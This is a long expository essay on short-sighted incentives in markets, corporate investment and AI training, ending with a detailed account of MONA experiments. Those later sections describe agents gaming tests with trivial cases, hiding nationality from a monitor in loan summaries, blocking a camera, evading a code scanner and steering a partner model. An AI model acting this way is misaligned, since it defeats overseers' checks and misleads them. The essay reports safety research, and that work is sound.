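Even traders who can wait for the payoff may disregard it if it is far enough away. Razen and colleagues ran 36 markets in an asset that would pay either 30 or 80 with equal probability, worth 55 on average. Half the markets lasted 8 periods and half lasted 14, and in half of each group the experimenters gave traders more cash along the way. The 8-period markets had no substantial bubbles, with or without the extra cash. Of the nine 14-period markets with extra cash, five had a strong bubble and crash, and the other four stayed fairly calm. Because the results were so split, the difference between these markets and the 14-period markets without extra cash was not statistically significant.

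Half the traders in these markets knew only the lower possible payoff and half knew only the higher one. The experimenters repeatedly asked them to guess the payoff they didn't know. During bubbles, these guesses rose and fell with the price, although the payoffs never changed. An overseer who sees other people's scores could make the same mistake and believe a project will produce more because others rated it highly.

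### How forecasts feed back into prices

*Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?* (Evans, Hommes and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed test of horizons. Its 240 participants, in 24 groups of ten, took part in 63 markets lasting 20 to 60 periods. The asset was a chicken that laid the same number of eggs every period. Each period there was a 5% chance that avian flu would kill all the chickens, which works like a discount factor of 0.95. A chicken that lays two eggs per period is then worth 2 × 0.95/0.05 = 38 eggs.

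Participants made forecasts, and a computer traded for them. Short-horizon forecasters predicted the next period's price, and long-horizon forecasters predicted the average price over the next ten periods. The share of long-horizon forecasters was 0%, 30%, 50% or 100%. At the end of each market, the experimenters paid everyone either for accurate forecasts or for the eggs that the trades had left them to eat, each with a 50% chance.

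Higher forecasts led the computer to buy more, which raised the price. If everyone makes the same forecast, the price is

fundamental value + ξ × (forecast − fundamental value)

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the strength of the feedback. If everyone looks T periods ahead and β is the discount factor of 0.95, then

ξ = (1 − β)Tβᵀ/(1 − βᵀ)

This gives 0.95 for one period and about 0.75 for ten.

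Suppose a chicken is worth 38 and everyone keeps forecasting 58. With ξ at 0.95, the price is 57, so the forecasters are wrong by 1 and earn 98% of the maximum for accuracy, even though the price is 19 too high. With ξ at 0.75, the price is 53, so they are wrong by 5 and earn about half the maximum. A short horizon therefore makes a shared mistake almost self-fulfilling and gives people little reason to correct it. Value functions have the same weakness, since estimates that nearly agree from one step to the next can still be far from the truth.

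Errors also last longer when ξ is higher. If everyone forecasts the last price they saw, an error of 20 shrinks to about 7 after 20 periods when ξ is 0.95, and to less than 0.1 when ξ is 0.75.

In mixed markets, the long-horizon forecasters had disproportionate influence. They contributed about 38% of the total feedback when they were 30% of participants, and 59% when they were half.

### How many far-sighted forecasters are enough

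For each market, Evans and colleagues estimated the starting price and the price the market was heading toward. They called convergence *weak* if the second price was closer to fundamental value than the first, and *strong* if they couldn't statistically distinguish the second price from fundamental value.

| Long-horizon forecasters | Feedback (ξ) | Weak convergence | Strong convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
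| 0% | 0.95 | 7 of 18 markets (39%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| 30% | 0.86 | 11 of 18 (61%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| 50% | 0.82 | 10 of 13 (77%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| 100% | 0.75 | 13 of 14 (93%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |

Evans and colleagues conclude that even a modest share of long-horizon forecasters is enough for convergence. That is a generous reading of the 30% row, but the size of the errors supports their conclusion better. Prices were on average 56 percentage points further from fundamental value with no long-horizon forecasters than with only long-horizon ones. A 30% share removed about 45 of those points, and a 50% share removed the rest. Even markets with only long-horizon forecasters usually didn't settle exactly at fundamental value. There were only six groups for each share, so the percentages are rough.

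Short-horizon and long-horizon participants also formed their forecasts differently. Among short-horizon participants, 56% made forecasts that fitted *trend-chasing*, which means expecting the latest price change to continue. More than a third of long-horizon participants instead adjusted their previous forecast part of the way towards the latest price, which dampens swings. This difference appeared even when both groups saw the same prices in the same market, so the forecasting task seems to have changed how people reasoned.

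Long-horizon forecasters also disagreed with each other more. In the half-and-half markets, their forecasts were nearly three times as spread out as those of short-horizon forecasters. This disagreement helped, because a bubble needs people to agree on the same wrong price. The need for agreement is a reason to worry about a system built from copies of one model, whose forecasts may be too similar.

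The same group usually went through several markets in a row, and prices tended to stray further from the right price in later ones, especially in three of the six groups with only short-horizon forecasters. In repeats of the Smith, Suchanek and Williams experiment, by contrast, large bubbles disappear once the same people have been through the market several times. One reason for the difference may be that Evans and colleagues changed the number of eggs between markets, so participants couldn't simply remember the right price. They seem to have relied on earlier prices anyway, because the starting price in each market was strongly correlated with prices at the end of the previous one (0.66), although a chicken's value had changed.

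Participants had little financial reason to change, because the share of long-horizon forecasters made little difference to what they earned for accuracy or for eggs. A developer who monitored only the components' rewards could miss this kind of mispricing completely.

### When a longer horizon might make things worse

Longer horizons don't stabilise every economy. Evans and colleagues say that a standard business-cycle model is very stable when people learn from experience and look only one step ahead. Evans, Guesnerie and McGough found in a 2019 paper that looking further ahead makes that model less stable.

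Asset markets could behave this way too. In *Asset price volatility and investment horizons* (Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra, 2021), participants forecast the price one, two or three periods ahead. A trader who will sell in H periods discounts the resale price H times, so the feedback is 1/(1 + r)ᴴ, where r is the interest rate. At 5% interest, it falls from 0.95 for one period to 0.91 for two and 0.86 for three.

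But a trend-chaser who looks further ahead also extends the trend further. Suppose the price has just risen by 10 and a forecaster expects each rise to be 80% as large as the one before. Participants don't yet know the current price, so a forecast for the next period covers two more rises, of 8 and 6.4, for a total of 14.4. A forecast for three periods ahead covers four rises, which total 23.6. This larger expected rise outweighs the weaker feedback. Anufriev and colleagues calculate that longer horizons make prices less stable if people expect each change to be more than about 44% of the last. Earlier experiments had typically found percentages of 40 or more, so Anufriev and colleagues predicted that prices would swing more at longer horizons.

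In a laboratory market experiment with 35 groups of six people and a fundamental value of 60, large bubbles appeared only when participants forecast one period ahead. In another version, a lower interest rate gave three-period forecasts the same feedback as one-period forecasts, but prices still tended to swing less with the three-period forecasts. This was mainly because people extended trends much less when they had to look further ahead. They also disagreed more. The stability therefore depended on a habit of human forecasters, which AI components might not share.

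The ten past prices that participants saw before making any forecasts also mattered. In all ten groups that saw a calm history, prices stayed fairly calm. More than half of the groups that saw larger swings later had substantial swings themselves, although the two sets of groups did not use significantly different forecasting rules.

A futures market, in which people agree today on a price for a later date, might provide some of the same benefit without changing anyone's trading horizon. Evans and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Noussair and Tucker in which futures markets led participants to think about more distant prices, which helped stabilise current ones. The AI equivalent would be to ask overseers to predict how they will value a project several steps later. Their predictions would still only be forecasts of later forecasts unless the last one were checked against a real result.

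### Language models as traders

Researchers have recently repeated several of these experiments with language models, and early results suggested that the models were more sensible than people. Henning and colleagues put 20 copies of a model in the market where a share was always worth 14. Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically missed that value by 0.7 and GPT-3.5 by about 5, compared with 21 for humans. When they mixed six models in one market, one of three runs produced a noticeable bubble. Hansen and Lee (2025) found in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* that language models also followed the crowd less than people do and relied more on their own information, although instructions could make them herd.

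Later experiments with more models are less reassuring. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models in a similar market. DeepSeek V3 priced the asset almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 70B was typically off by about 11. The newer Llama 3.3 70B was off by only 0.2, so a developer can't assume a model will behave like its predecessor. Pairing a bubble-prone model with a steady one sometimes reduced the error, but sometimes left it as large as with the bubble-prone model alone. Bubbles shrank significantly when prompts discouraged particular biases and grew when prompts encouraged them.

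The models in this study also chased trends over long horizons. A recent price rise affected their forecast of the total return over the next ten periods five times as much as their forecast for the current period. Some increase is expected because the ten-period forecast covers more time. But people in Anufriev and colleagues' experiment became more cautious about trends when looking further ahead, and the models showed little sign of this. Far-sighted language models may therefore not stabilise a market as far-sighted people do.

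Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a market in which people form bubbles particularly easily. Six participants forecast the next price of an asset worth 60, with feedback of about 0.95. Five of the six human groups in the original experiment had formed bubbles. Of the 15 language models, each tested in a market with copies of itself:

- Four formed a bubble every time, and a fifth did so in 40% of runs. In the largest bubbles, the price reached about 950.
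- Three priced the asset at or very near 60 (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash).
- Seven formed no bubbles, but most of their copies made biased forecasts.

More reasoning didn't always help. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, produced bubbles with reasoning on but not with it off. Saxena and colleagues think moderately capable models are most at risk because they can project an accelerating trend but don't work out the fundamental value. Memory may matter too. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that prices converged only when the memory setting was at least 3. This need for memory is a drawback for components designed to remember little.

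The most worrying results came from mixed markets. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market. Only two of them formed bubbles on their own, but about half of the 50 mixed runs had a bubble, some after 25 quiet periods. Testing each model separately would not have predicted this.

The next experiment put one stronger model, either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash, in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models worked out that the asset was worth 60 and began by forecasting that price. This earned them little, because the reward was for predicting the next price, so they switched to following the trend. Gemini 3 Flash worked out how the others were forecasting and exploited their mistakes, earning 536 points per period while the Qwen copies averaged 388. It also made the bubbles faster and sharper. GPT-5 Mini was more cautious and slowed the bubbles down, but earned only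 320. A developer who kept the highest-earning component would therefore have chosen the one that made the market less stable.

Several of the stronger models recognised the original experiment, published in 2008. Gemini 3 Flash cited the pricing formula, which its instructions didn't include. Some of the models that priced the asset correctly may therefore have relied on training data about the experiment. The smaller models showed no sign of recognising it, so prior exposure can't explain their bubbles.

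Language models can also correct prices when they have good information about the asset. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market that mixed copies of one model with traders who bought and sold at random. As the models replaced the random traders, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. The models could measure the gap between the price and that value, and they traded to close it. In Saxena and colleagues' market, by contrast, a model that forecast the true value while everyone else chased a trend lost points.

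Even traders who know a price is wrong may not correct it if the payoff is too far away. Suppose a contract is certain to pay $1 and sells for 95 cents. Buying it is an excellent deal if it pays in four days. But if it pays in two years, the buyer gains about 5%, while a savings account at 5% a year would earn about 10%. At that interest rate, the savings account is the better choice whenever the contract sells for more than about 91 cents, so the price can stay wrong.

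*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models bet on future events. Prices were less accurate and there was less trading when bets took two years to pay out instead of four days. Paying interest on the money tied up in bets removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy and raised participation from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% in the four-day markets.

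## When nobody is paid to look after the distant future

When a contract that is certain to pay $1 in two years sells for less than it should, the distant payoff has too little influence on the price. This is not a bubble, because nobody expects too much from the contract. In more serious cases of neglect, the payoff has no influence on the people making today's decision, even if they are careful and well informed.

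In a well-functioning stock market, companies shouldn't neglect the distant future. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that even the most impatient shareholder gains when a company modernises a factory, just as a landowner gains from planting trees even if he sells within a year. But this requires investors to see the investment, traders to find it worth studying, and somebody to own the result.

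### Investments that outsiders cannot see

Unlike a new factory, extra spending on staff to look after clients is hard for investors to see, because in the accounts it looks like any other running cost. Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that managers who care about the share price will cut such hidden investments even when investors are perfectly rational.

Suppose shareholders require a return of 10% a year, and a manager plans to sell 5% of their own shares this year. Investors use current earnings to forecast later ones, so for every extra £1 of earnings per share they raise their forecast for each future year by 20p. An extra 20p a year forever is worth £2 at 10%, so the share price rises by £2.

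If the manager cuts £1 per share of client care, they gain the £1 plus 5% of the £2 rise, or £1.10 in all. The cost comes next year, when the manager will still own 95% of the shares. The cut pays for the manager unless it costs the company more than £1.27 next year. The manager therefore drops every hidden investment that returns less than 27%, although shareholders would want to keep everything that returns more than 10%. In general, the lowest return h that the manager will accept is given by

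1 + h = (1 + r)(1 + fw/r)/(1 − f)

where r is the required return, f is the fraction of shares the manager will sell, and w is the weight investors put on current earnings (0.2 in the example). If f is 0, h equals r and nothing goes wrong. If f is 10%, h is 47%. The economist Michael Jensen had argued that managers neglect the long run when they care too little about the share price. In Stein's model, caring more about it makes the neglect worse.

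Investors know that managers inflate earnings this way, and they subtract the usual amount. But if a manager stopped, the company would report lower earnings, investors would still subtract the usual amount, and it would look as if the company had had a bad year. So managers keep cutting even though it deceives nobody. Similarly, if an overseer knew that AI components skip work the overseer can't see, and marked all of them down for it, a component that did the work would look worse than those that skipped it.

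The pressure is weaker where current earnings are a poor guide to the future. A money manager told Stein that analysts of high-tech start-ups joke that they don't worry about current earnings until those earnings turn positive.

### Why traders ignore slow news

Sometimes investors could find out about the distant future but have no reason to. *Herd on the Street* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models a share whose payoff is the sum of two unknown amounts. One might be the profit from a company's current products and the other from a drug still in the laboratory. Each trader has time to study only one of them. Half the traders' orders go through on the first day and half on the second, and everyone sells on the third.

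If the full payoff is sure to become public by the third day, traders want to know what others don't. When most of them study current products, the price already reflects those products, so a trader can make more money by studying the drug. Traders therefore divide their efforts in the way that makes prices most accurate.

If the payoff is sure to stay hidden until after the third day, a trader who buys on the first day gains only if others with the same information push the price up on the second. A trader who is the only one to study the drug may be right about it, but nobody else will buy on that information and raise the price in time. The only stable outcomes are that everyone studies current products or everyone studies the drug.

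In simulations with 20 traders, a 25% chance that the payoff would become public in time was enough for traders to split evenly between studying its two components, but a 5% chance was not. At 0.5%, one possible outcome was for most traders to study something unrelated to the payoff, such as patterns in a price chart. When traders herd on one of the two components, the price is still the best estimate anyone could make from the trades, so this isn't a bubble, but the price doesn't reflect the other component.

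The model doesn't explain why the drug would be the neglected half, since the herd could form around either. *Arbitrage Chains* (Dow and Gorton, 1994) gives a reason why distant events in particular are neglected. A trader who has good news about a distant event but must sell soon will buy only if another informed trader is likely to have pushed the price up by then. That second trader needs a third, and so on until the event. The further away the event is, the more traders the chain needs, so informed traders wait to buy until it is close enough.

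Short-horizon investors also risk having to sell at a bad moment. In the model in *Investment Horizons and Asset Prices under Asymmetric Information* (Albagli, 2012), investors who live for only two periods have to pass the entire risk of the market to the next generation every period. Prices swing more as a result. Informed investors trade cautiously, and others can learn less from the price.

The twenty timber owners avoided these problems because every buyer knew what the harvest would be worth. If only a few buyers knew, an owner leaving in a year would have to hope that one of them turned up.

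Traders' short-sighted research can also change what companies do. Froot and colleagues note that if every trader studies current earnings, a manager whose pay depends on the share price will spend no time on research and development. The herding disappears if new informed traders are certain to arrive on the third day and hold the share until it pays. That fits the chicken market, where a minority of long-horizon forecasters removed most of the error.

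### Payoffs that nobody can own

Some research has distant benefits that no company can charge for. Companies have little reason to pay for a large trial of whether an exercise routine prevents heart disease, for example, because anyone could use the result for free. Patents solve this problem for drugs, but only for a limited time. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before trials on patients begin, so a slow trial leaves less time to sell the drug under patent.

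*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) calculates how much this matters. Suppose each year of delay takes 5% off a drug's value, partly because something better may replace it. If development takes 3 years after the patent filing, the monopoly covers 58% of the drug's discounted useful life. If it takes 18 years, the monopoly covers only 10%, or about 30% if the company gets back the full five years that a 1984 law can restore. Excessive impatience compounds the problem. If the company takes off a further 5% a year, the 58% falls to 36% and the 10% to 4%.

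Cancer is a good place to look for the effect, because a trial that has to show longer survival takes longer when patients live longer. Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials from 2011. One, on advanced cancer, took 3 years, and a private company paid for it. The other, on early cancer, took 18 years and had public funding. The same pattern appears in their count of trials from 1973 to 2011:

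| Who the trials were for | Alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs | about 10% | 11,923 |
| Patients whose cancer had spread nearby | about 50% | 10,404 |
| Patients whose cancer had not spread | about 70% | 6,083 |
| People trying to avoid getting cancer | – | 523 |

Early cancers might be harder to study, or patients might want the drugs less. To check, the researchers looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, where regulators accept blood counts as early evidence that a drug works. Such a stand-in for the final result, called a *surrogate endpoint*, keeps trials short even when patients live for years. Among these cancers, those with better survival did not have fewer trials. A surrogate saves little time when patients die quickly, and in those cases blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. That makes it less likely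 that blood cancers are easier to study.

Even a perfectly far-sighted society would prefer quick trials, so the study also compared publicly and privately funded trials. For every 10-point rise in the survival rate, there were about 9% fewer public trials and 13% fewer private ones. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all were public. Sponsors were unknown for about half of all trials, but that would bias the comparison only if the missing data were related to survival.

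If trials for other cancers had been as short as those for blood cancers, Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone would have gained about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion. This estimate is very rough (the confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion) and includes the ordinary benefit of getting drugs sooner. The study also can't separate the effect of corporate impatience from that of patent time lost during trials. It does show that private research tends to avoid slow projects, and that a good early measure of success can correct much of this.

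A bad early measure could do harm. Levels of a protein called PSA tend to be higher when prostate cancer is more extensive, but the protein doesn't drive the disease, so a drug that lowers PSA might not help anyone live longer. Finding a good measure is also slow work that nobody is responsible for doing. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, established the link between blood pressure and heart disease. Any company that had paid for the study would have been helping its competitors.

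### How much harm short-termism does

Comparing public and private companies gives some idea of the effect on ordinary investment. In a study of about 300,000 company-years between 2001 and 2011, described in NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, private companies invested nearly twice as much as public companies of similar size in the same industry. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, by Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, reports that public companies also responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react most to earnings news. Stein's model predicts this difference between industries, since a larger reaction means a larger w. But companies choose whether to list, so the comparison relies on the assumption that private ones differ mainly in facing less short-term pressure.

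In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023), Terry looked at companies that only just met Wall Street's earnings forecasts. Their R&D grew more slowly and they innovated less afterwards, while managers who just missed the forecasts earned less. Terry then built a model of the whole economy, in which earnings pressure raises the value of the average company by about 1% because it stops managers from pursuing their own interests. But other companies and customers lose out, because they get much of the benefit of R&D. Marginal Revolution's *The costs of short-termism?* (2023) reports that the pressure lowers growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and social welfare by about 1%. At that rate, output after a century would be about 5% smaller. In Terry's 2017 draft, the loss of growth was twice as large, so the estimate depends a good deal on the model.

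Managers can sacrifice more than R&D. Stein suggested that they might also set prices too high and lose customers later. Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2023) estimate that short-termism raises companies' markups by 8% on average and lowers consumers' welfare by 4%, a figure that also comes from a model.

The legal scholar Mark Roe and the economist Steven Kaplan doubt that short-termism does much harm to the economy as a whole. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* sets out some of the evidence on both sides. American companies spend record amounts on R&D, and investors pay high prices relative to current earnings, which would be odd if they ignored the future. But surveys find that managers demand higher returns than their cost of capital justifies and give up profitable investments to meet earnings targets.

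The high prices are good evidence that investors don't generally ignore distant profits. They are weaker evidence against Stein's argument, in which investors value the future correctly but managers still cut what investors can't see. Jensen's older argument, that share prices rise when companies announce new investments, has the same weakness. If managers approve only projects that return at least 27%, investors should welcome the announcements even if managers are rejecting other worthwhile projects. Record R&D spending doesn't settle the question either, because a large total can include very little slow research, as it did for cancer prevention. The sceptics are probably right that the effect on overall growth is small, but the harm to particular kinds of slow or hidden work can still be large.

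### Models trained on immediate ratings

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a review mostly by Google researchers, describes a similar problem in chatbots, which developers train partly on people's ratings of single replies. A user can easily tell whether an answer was quick, clear and pleasant, but not whether a year of such answers has made them worse at their job.

The review cites a year-long study in which cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. It also cites research suggesting that chatbots which tend to agree with people make them less likely to see their own part in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. The review also cites benefits, such as AI companions that can reduce loneliness and carefully designed tutoring that can help students learn. It makes no measurements of its own and doesn't claim that training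 on ratings is the only cause of the harms. None of these studies compared a model trained on immediate ratings with one trained on users' later welfare, so the size of the training effect is unknown.

All three economic problems have a counterpart here. Teaching someone to solve a problem is a hidden investment, because its immediate effect is a slower answer. A person paid to rate replies gains nothing by finding out how the user is doing six months later. And if people who get instant answers stop adding to shared sources of knowledge, as some researchers fear, the loss falls on people who never rated the replies.

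Giving a system a longer horizon doesn't help if it is optimizing for the wrong thing. Early recommender systems, which choose what people see online, were built to get clicks and likes. Many platforms later switched to longer-term measures, mostly of whether users kept using the service. According to the review, such measures can make addiction and isolation worse, because addicted users also keep using the service.

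The review uses "myopia" to describe a fault, while the safety researchers in earlier sections use it to describe a safeguard. These views are compatible because the review objects to what the reward leaves out, whereas the safety proposal limits what a component will give up to get later reward.

### Who holds a claim on the payoff

Because the landowner could sell the plantation, they had a claim on the harvest from the moment of planting. Stein's manager owns shares, which are a claim on the company's whole future, but their sale price doesn't reflect the part of that future that depends on client care. A drug company's claim may expire before the drug is first sold.

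Budish and colleagues suggest starting the patent clock when a drug reaches the market, so that protection would last equally long however slow the trials were, but this would not reduce any excessive impatience. A good surrogate endpoint would help with both problems, because the company would get its answer and its income sooner. Neither remedy is available for a chatbot that spends ten minutes teaching a student to solve an equation. Its only reward is the rating the student gives that evening, whether or not the student passes the exam in June.

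## Myopic training with far-sighted approval

A good teacher could watch the chatbot that evening and judge whether its ten minutes of explanation had made the student more likely to pass in June. Including that judgement in the chatbot's reward would encourage it to teach without requiring it to pursue the June result. Farquhar and colleagues published this idea in 2025 as Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). An overseer scores each step by how useful it seems likely to be later, and training gives the agent no credit for anything that happens after that step.

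Farquhar and colleagues drew on the work of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the one with the highest estimate. In chess it would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, which aren't always the best moves. Christiano accepted this weaker performance because, like Shah, he expected mistakes in an overseer's approval to do less harm than mistakes in a goal. For example, an agent with a careless overseer will probably just do careless work.

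### Three objectives

With ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state s learns to pick the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + γv(s′)

where v(s′) is the reward it can expect from the next state onwards. Setting γ to 0 leaves only

r(s, a)

MONA keeps γ at 0 but adds a second term:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the reward the task gives at this step, and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps.

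Take again the coding agent that can patch a bug for 5, or collect 10 after two steps spent either tracing the cause or disabling the test. With γ at 0.9 for the ordinary agent, and an overseer who values later reward in the same way, its first step is worth:

| First step | Ordinary training | Myopic, no approval | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Start tracing the cause | 8.1 | 0 | 0 + 8.1 |
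| Start disabling the test | 8.1 | 0 | 0 + whatever the overseer thinks it is worth |

The overseer will give the last option no extra approval if they see no reason why disabling a test would help, even if they don't recognise it as tampering. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a company that scans its agent's outgoing code for anything malicious. Ordinary training against the scanner might teach the agent to compress its code so that the scanner misses it. An overseer who has never thought of this trick would see no advantage in compressed code, and so would give it no extra approval.

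The system's foresight is then in the approval signal, and its accuracy depends only on the overseer's judgement, because under this method the overseer may not check what actually happened. The overseer can take as long as they like to decide. They could run a forecasting exercise, commission months of research or ask the agent to explain its action, although an explanation also gives the agent a chance to persuade them.

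Approval serves as a value function here, so an agent guided by an expert's value estimates can outperform the expert. A perfect imitator would only match the expert, so MONA has more potential than imitation to exceed human performance.

### What the theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues state their safety claim as a theorem about what an agent has an incentive to control. The theorem applies to a diagram with an arrow from each event to whatever that event directly affects. The agent has an incentive to control an event if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that event, to a reward that counts in its training.

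In ordinary training, such a path runs from the action to the state it produces, then to every later state and reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of these states. For a MONA agent, later rewards still arrive but don't count towards the action, so the only paths run from the action through the state it produces to the immediate reward and the approval.

A MONA agent still gains by making the overseer think that a useless action will help. For instance, the chatbot could give the teacher the impression that the student had understood. MONA replaces multi-step reward hacking with the single-step kind, which Farquhar and colleagues consider easier to detect and usually less dangerous, because a single action has less scope to change the world.

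The proof is a few lines long and rests mainly on the diagram, which assumes that no later event affects the approval. The theorem describes what training rewards, but a model may have picked up other aims elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues add that a MONA agent could still reach a multi-step hack by accident, if each step towards it happened to look best to the overseer.

### Writing tests and then code

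Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In the main comparisons, both agents got the same reward for each step and differed only in whether reward from later steps also reinforced earlier ones. This matters because some developers already score each step of an agent's work and might expect that to be enough.

In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. The code's score was the share of tests it passed, with a small penalty for length, and it counted for ten times as much as the test score. (Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left it room to improve.)

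Trivial and thorough tests could both earn the full 0.1 for correctness. Suppose switching to trivial tests raised the code's score from 0.7 to 1. The ordinary agent's total would rise from 0.8 to 1.1, so training would reinforce the trivial tests. The MONA agent's reward for writing tests would be 0.1 either way.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had to write a program that sorts a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten training runs of each kind, the ordinary agents scored higher on their own tests, and the MONA agents scored higher on thorough tests the researchers had withheld. The MONA agents had also tried trivial tests during training, but got no extra reward for them.

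The approval ignored thoroughness, so it gave the MONA agents no direct incentive to write thorough tests either. Their tests were probably better largely because of habits the model already had. A component that started with worse habits might have kept those too.

### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the same model reviewed made-up loan applications. The right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time, and matched their cash flow (whether they earned more than they spent) 70% of the time. The agent first summarised the application and then decided from the summary alone. A monitor, also a language model, took points off the summary for any reference to nationality, however indirect.

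A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and one that used it could average 1.

The ordinary agent scored nearly 1, and the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of a possible 1. It had learned to convey nationality through its summaries without mentioning it. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, the best possible without using nationality. To confirm that the ordinary agent was conveying nationality, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and kept the same answer as the right one. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's barely changed. These results held across five runs of each method.

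The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed nationality covertly. They suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can create a hidden channel between two steps, but weaker evidence that punishing the open channel creates it.

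### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used a simple game, which allowed longer sequences of moves. An agent on a four-by-four grid has up to 50 moves to push one of two boxes into a hole. Its reward is 1 for each box in the hole, minus 0.01 for each move. The game ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then get both boxes into the hole. The reward would be 1.84 for a 16-move version of this hack, compared with 0.94 for a 6-move version of the intended solution.

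The researchers calculated the approval from the value of each position to an agent that always delivers exactly one box. They added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer, and varied both the noise and the number of steps the agent looked ahead.

With perfect approval, an agent looking one step ahead did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, the one-step agent did the task less consistently and a longer horizon helped. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some intermediate horizon performed well without hacking. With no approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do anything useful, but they avoided the hack better than agents with very noisy approval, so unreliable approval can be less safe than none.

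In another version, the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, so it could look further ahead before it began to hack. A safe horizon therefore depends on how many steps the easiest hack takes, which a developer usually won't know.

Random noise is also a mild kind of error. The camera experiment didn't test an overseer with a consistent bias, like the one who overvalued polished progress reports.

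Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with a neural network in place of an exact calculation. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final figures from the data they released:

| | Ordinary training | MONA with perfect approval |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |

This is a check of the original data, not a new training run, and no real overseer could give perfect approval. When Heath used approval from a model that had to learn what to approve, the agent usually failed at the task.

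The researchers also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the habit once blocking was no longer rewarded. This suggests that MONA can remove hacks an agent already knows, as well as keep agents from discovering them.

### When approval comes from a partner

Judging a summary by reading it is difficult. A more obvious method is to give it to a second model and see whether that model makes the right loan decision. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a second model that was *frozen*, meaning it never changed during training. The model being trained wrote the summary, the frozen model made a decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary.

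The hacking came back in this setup, even though the trained model gets no credit for anything it does later and so has no incentive to coordinate with its future self. The trained model learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality, and changing the nationality on an application again hurt the score.

The frozen model responded to the summaries as it always would have, without having learned a code or agreed to anything. Training taught the other model which summaries got the response that led to approval. In terms of the theorem, the diagram had gained a path from the summary, through the frozen model's decision, to the approval, so the trained model had an incentive to control that decision even though it still optimized only one step ahead.

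At various points in training, the researchers also gave an agent's summaries to a frozen Gemini model and measured how much worse it scored than the agent did when deciding for itself. For ordinary agents, the gap was small at first, so the early hack worked nearly as well on the frozen model. Later the gap grew to around half the agents' own score, apparently because they had developed a signal that they could read better than the frozen model could.

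Farquhar and colleagues call the early version a single-step hack because it needs little coordination between the agent's two steps. Yet they describe much the same behaviour as multi-step hacking when the partner is frozen. The distinction blurs once components are joined, because one component's single step can be the first half of a two-step hack that another component completes without detecting the hack.

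This is the paper's most important result for anyone building a system from myopic components. Suppose a developer trains one component to summarise documents and another to make decisions from the summaries. The experiment shows that scoring the summariser by how good the decisions are can teach it to steer the other component in ways nobody intended, even if both have a discount factor of 0. This is the natural way to score it, since the summaries are meant to inform the decisions. To keep MONA's protection, someone has to judge instead whether the summary seems good, without seeing what the next component does with it.

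The result comes from a single task in which the hack was very profitable, so it doesn't show how often this would happen elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues also tried to study two models that learned while bidding against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the models to take turns winning at very low prices, and expected MONA to prevent this by letting each model learn from only one auction at a time. Under ordinary training, the models sometimes tried to collude and found several ways to signal how much they were willing to pay, but they always went back to competing, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the training set-up and call the results inconclusive, since there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

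### How big a step should be

MONA does nothing about single-step hacking. In the programming experiment, some agents wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test. The penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this, but that was an ordinary fix that would have worked just as well without MONA.

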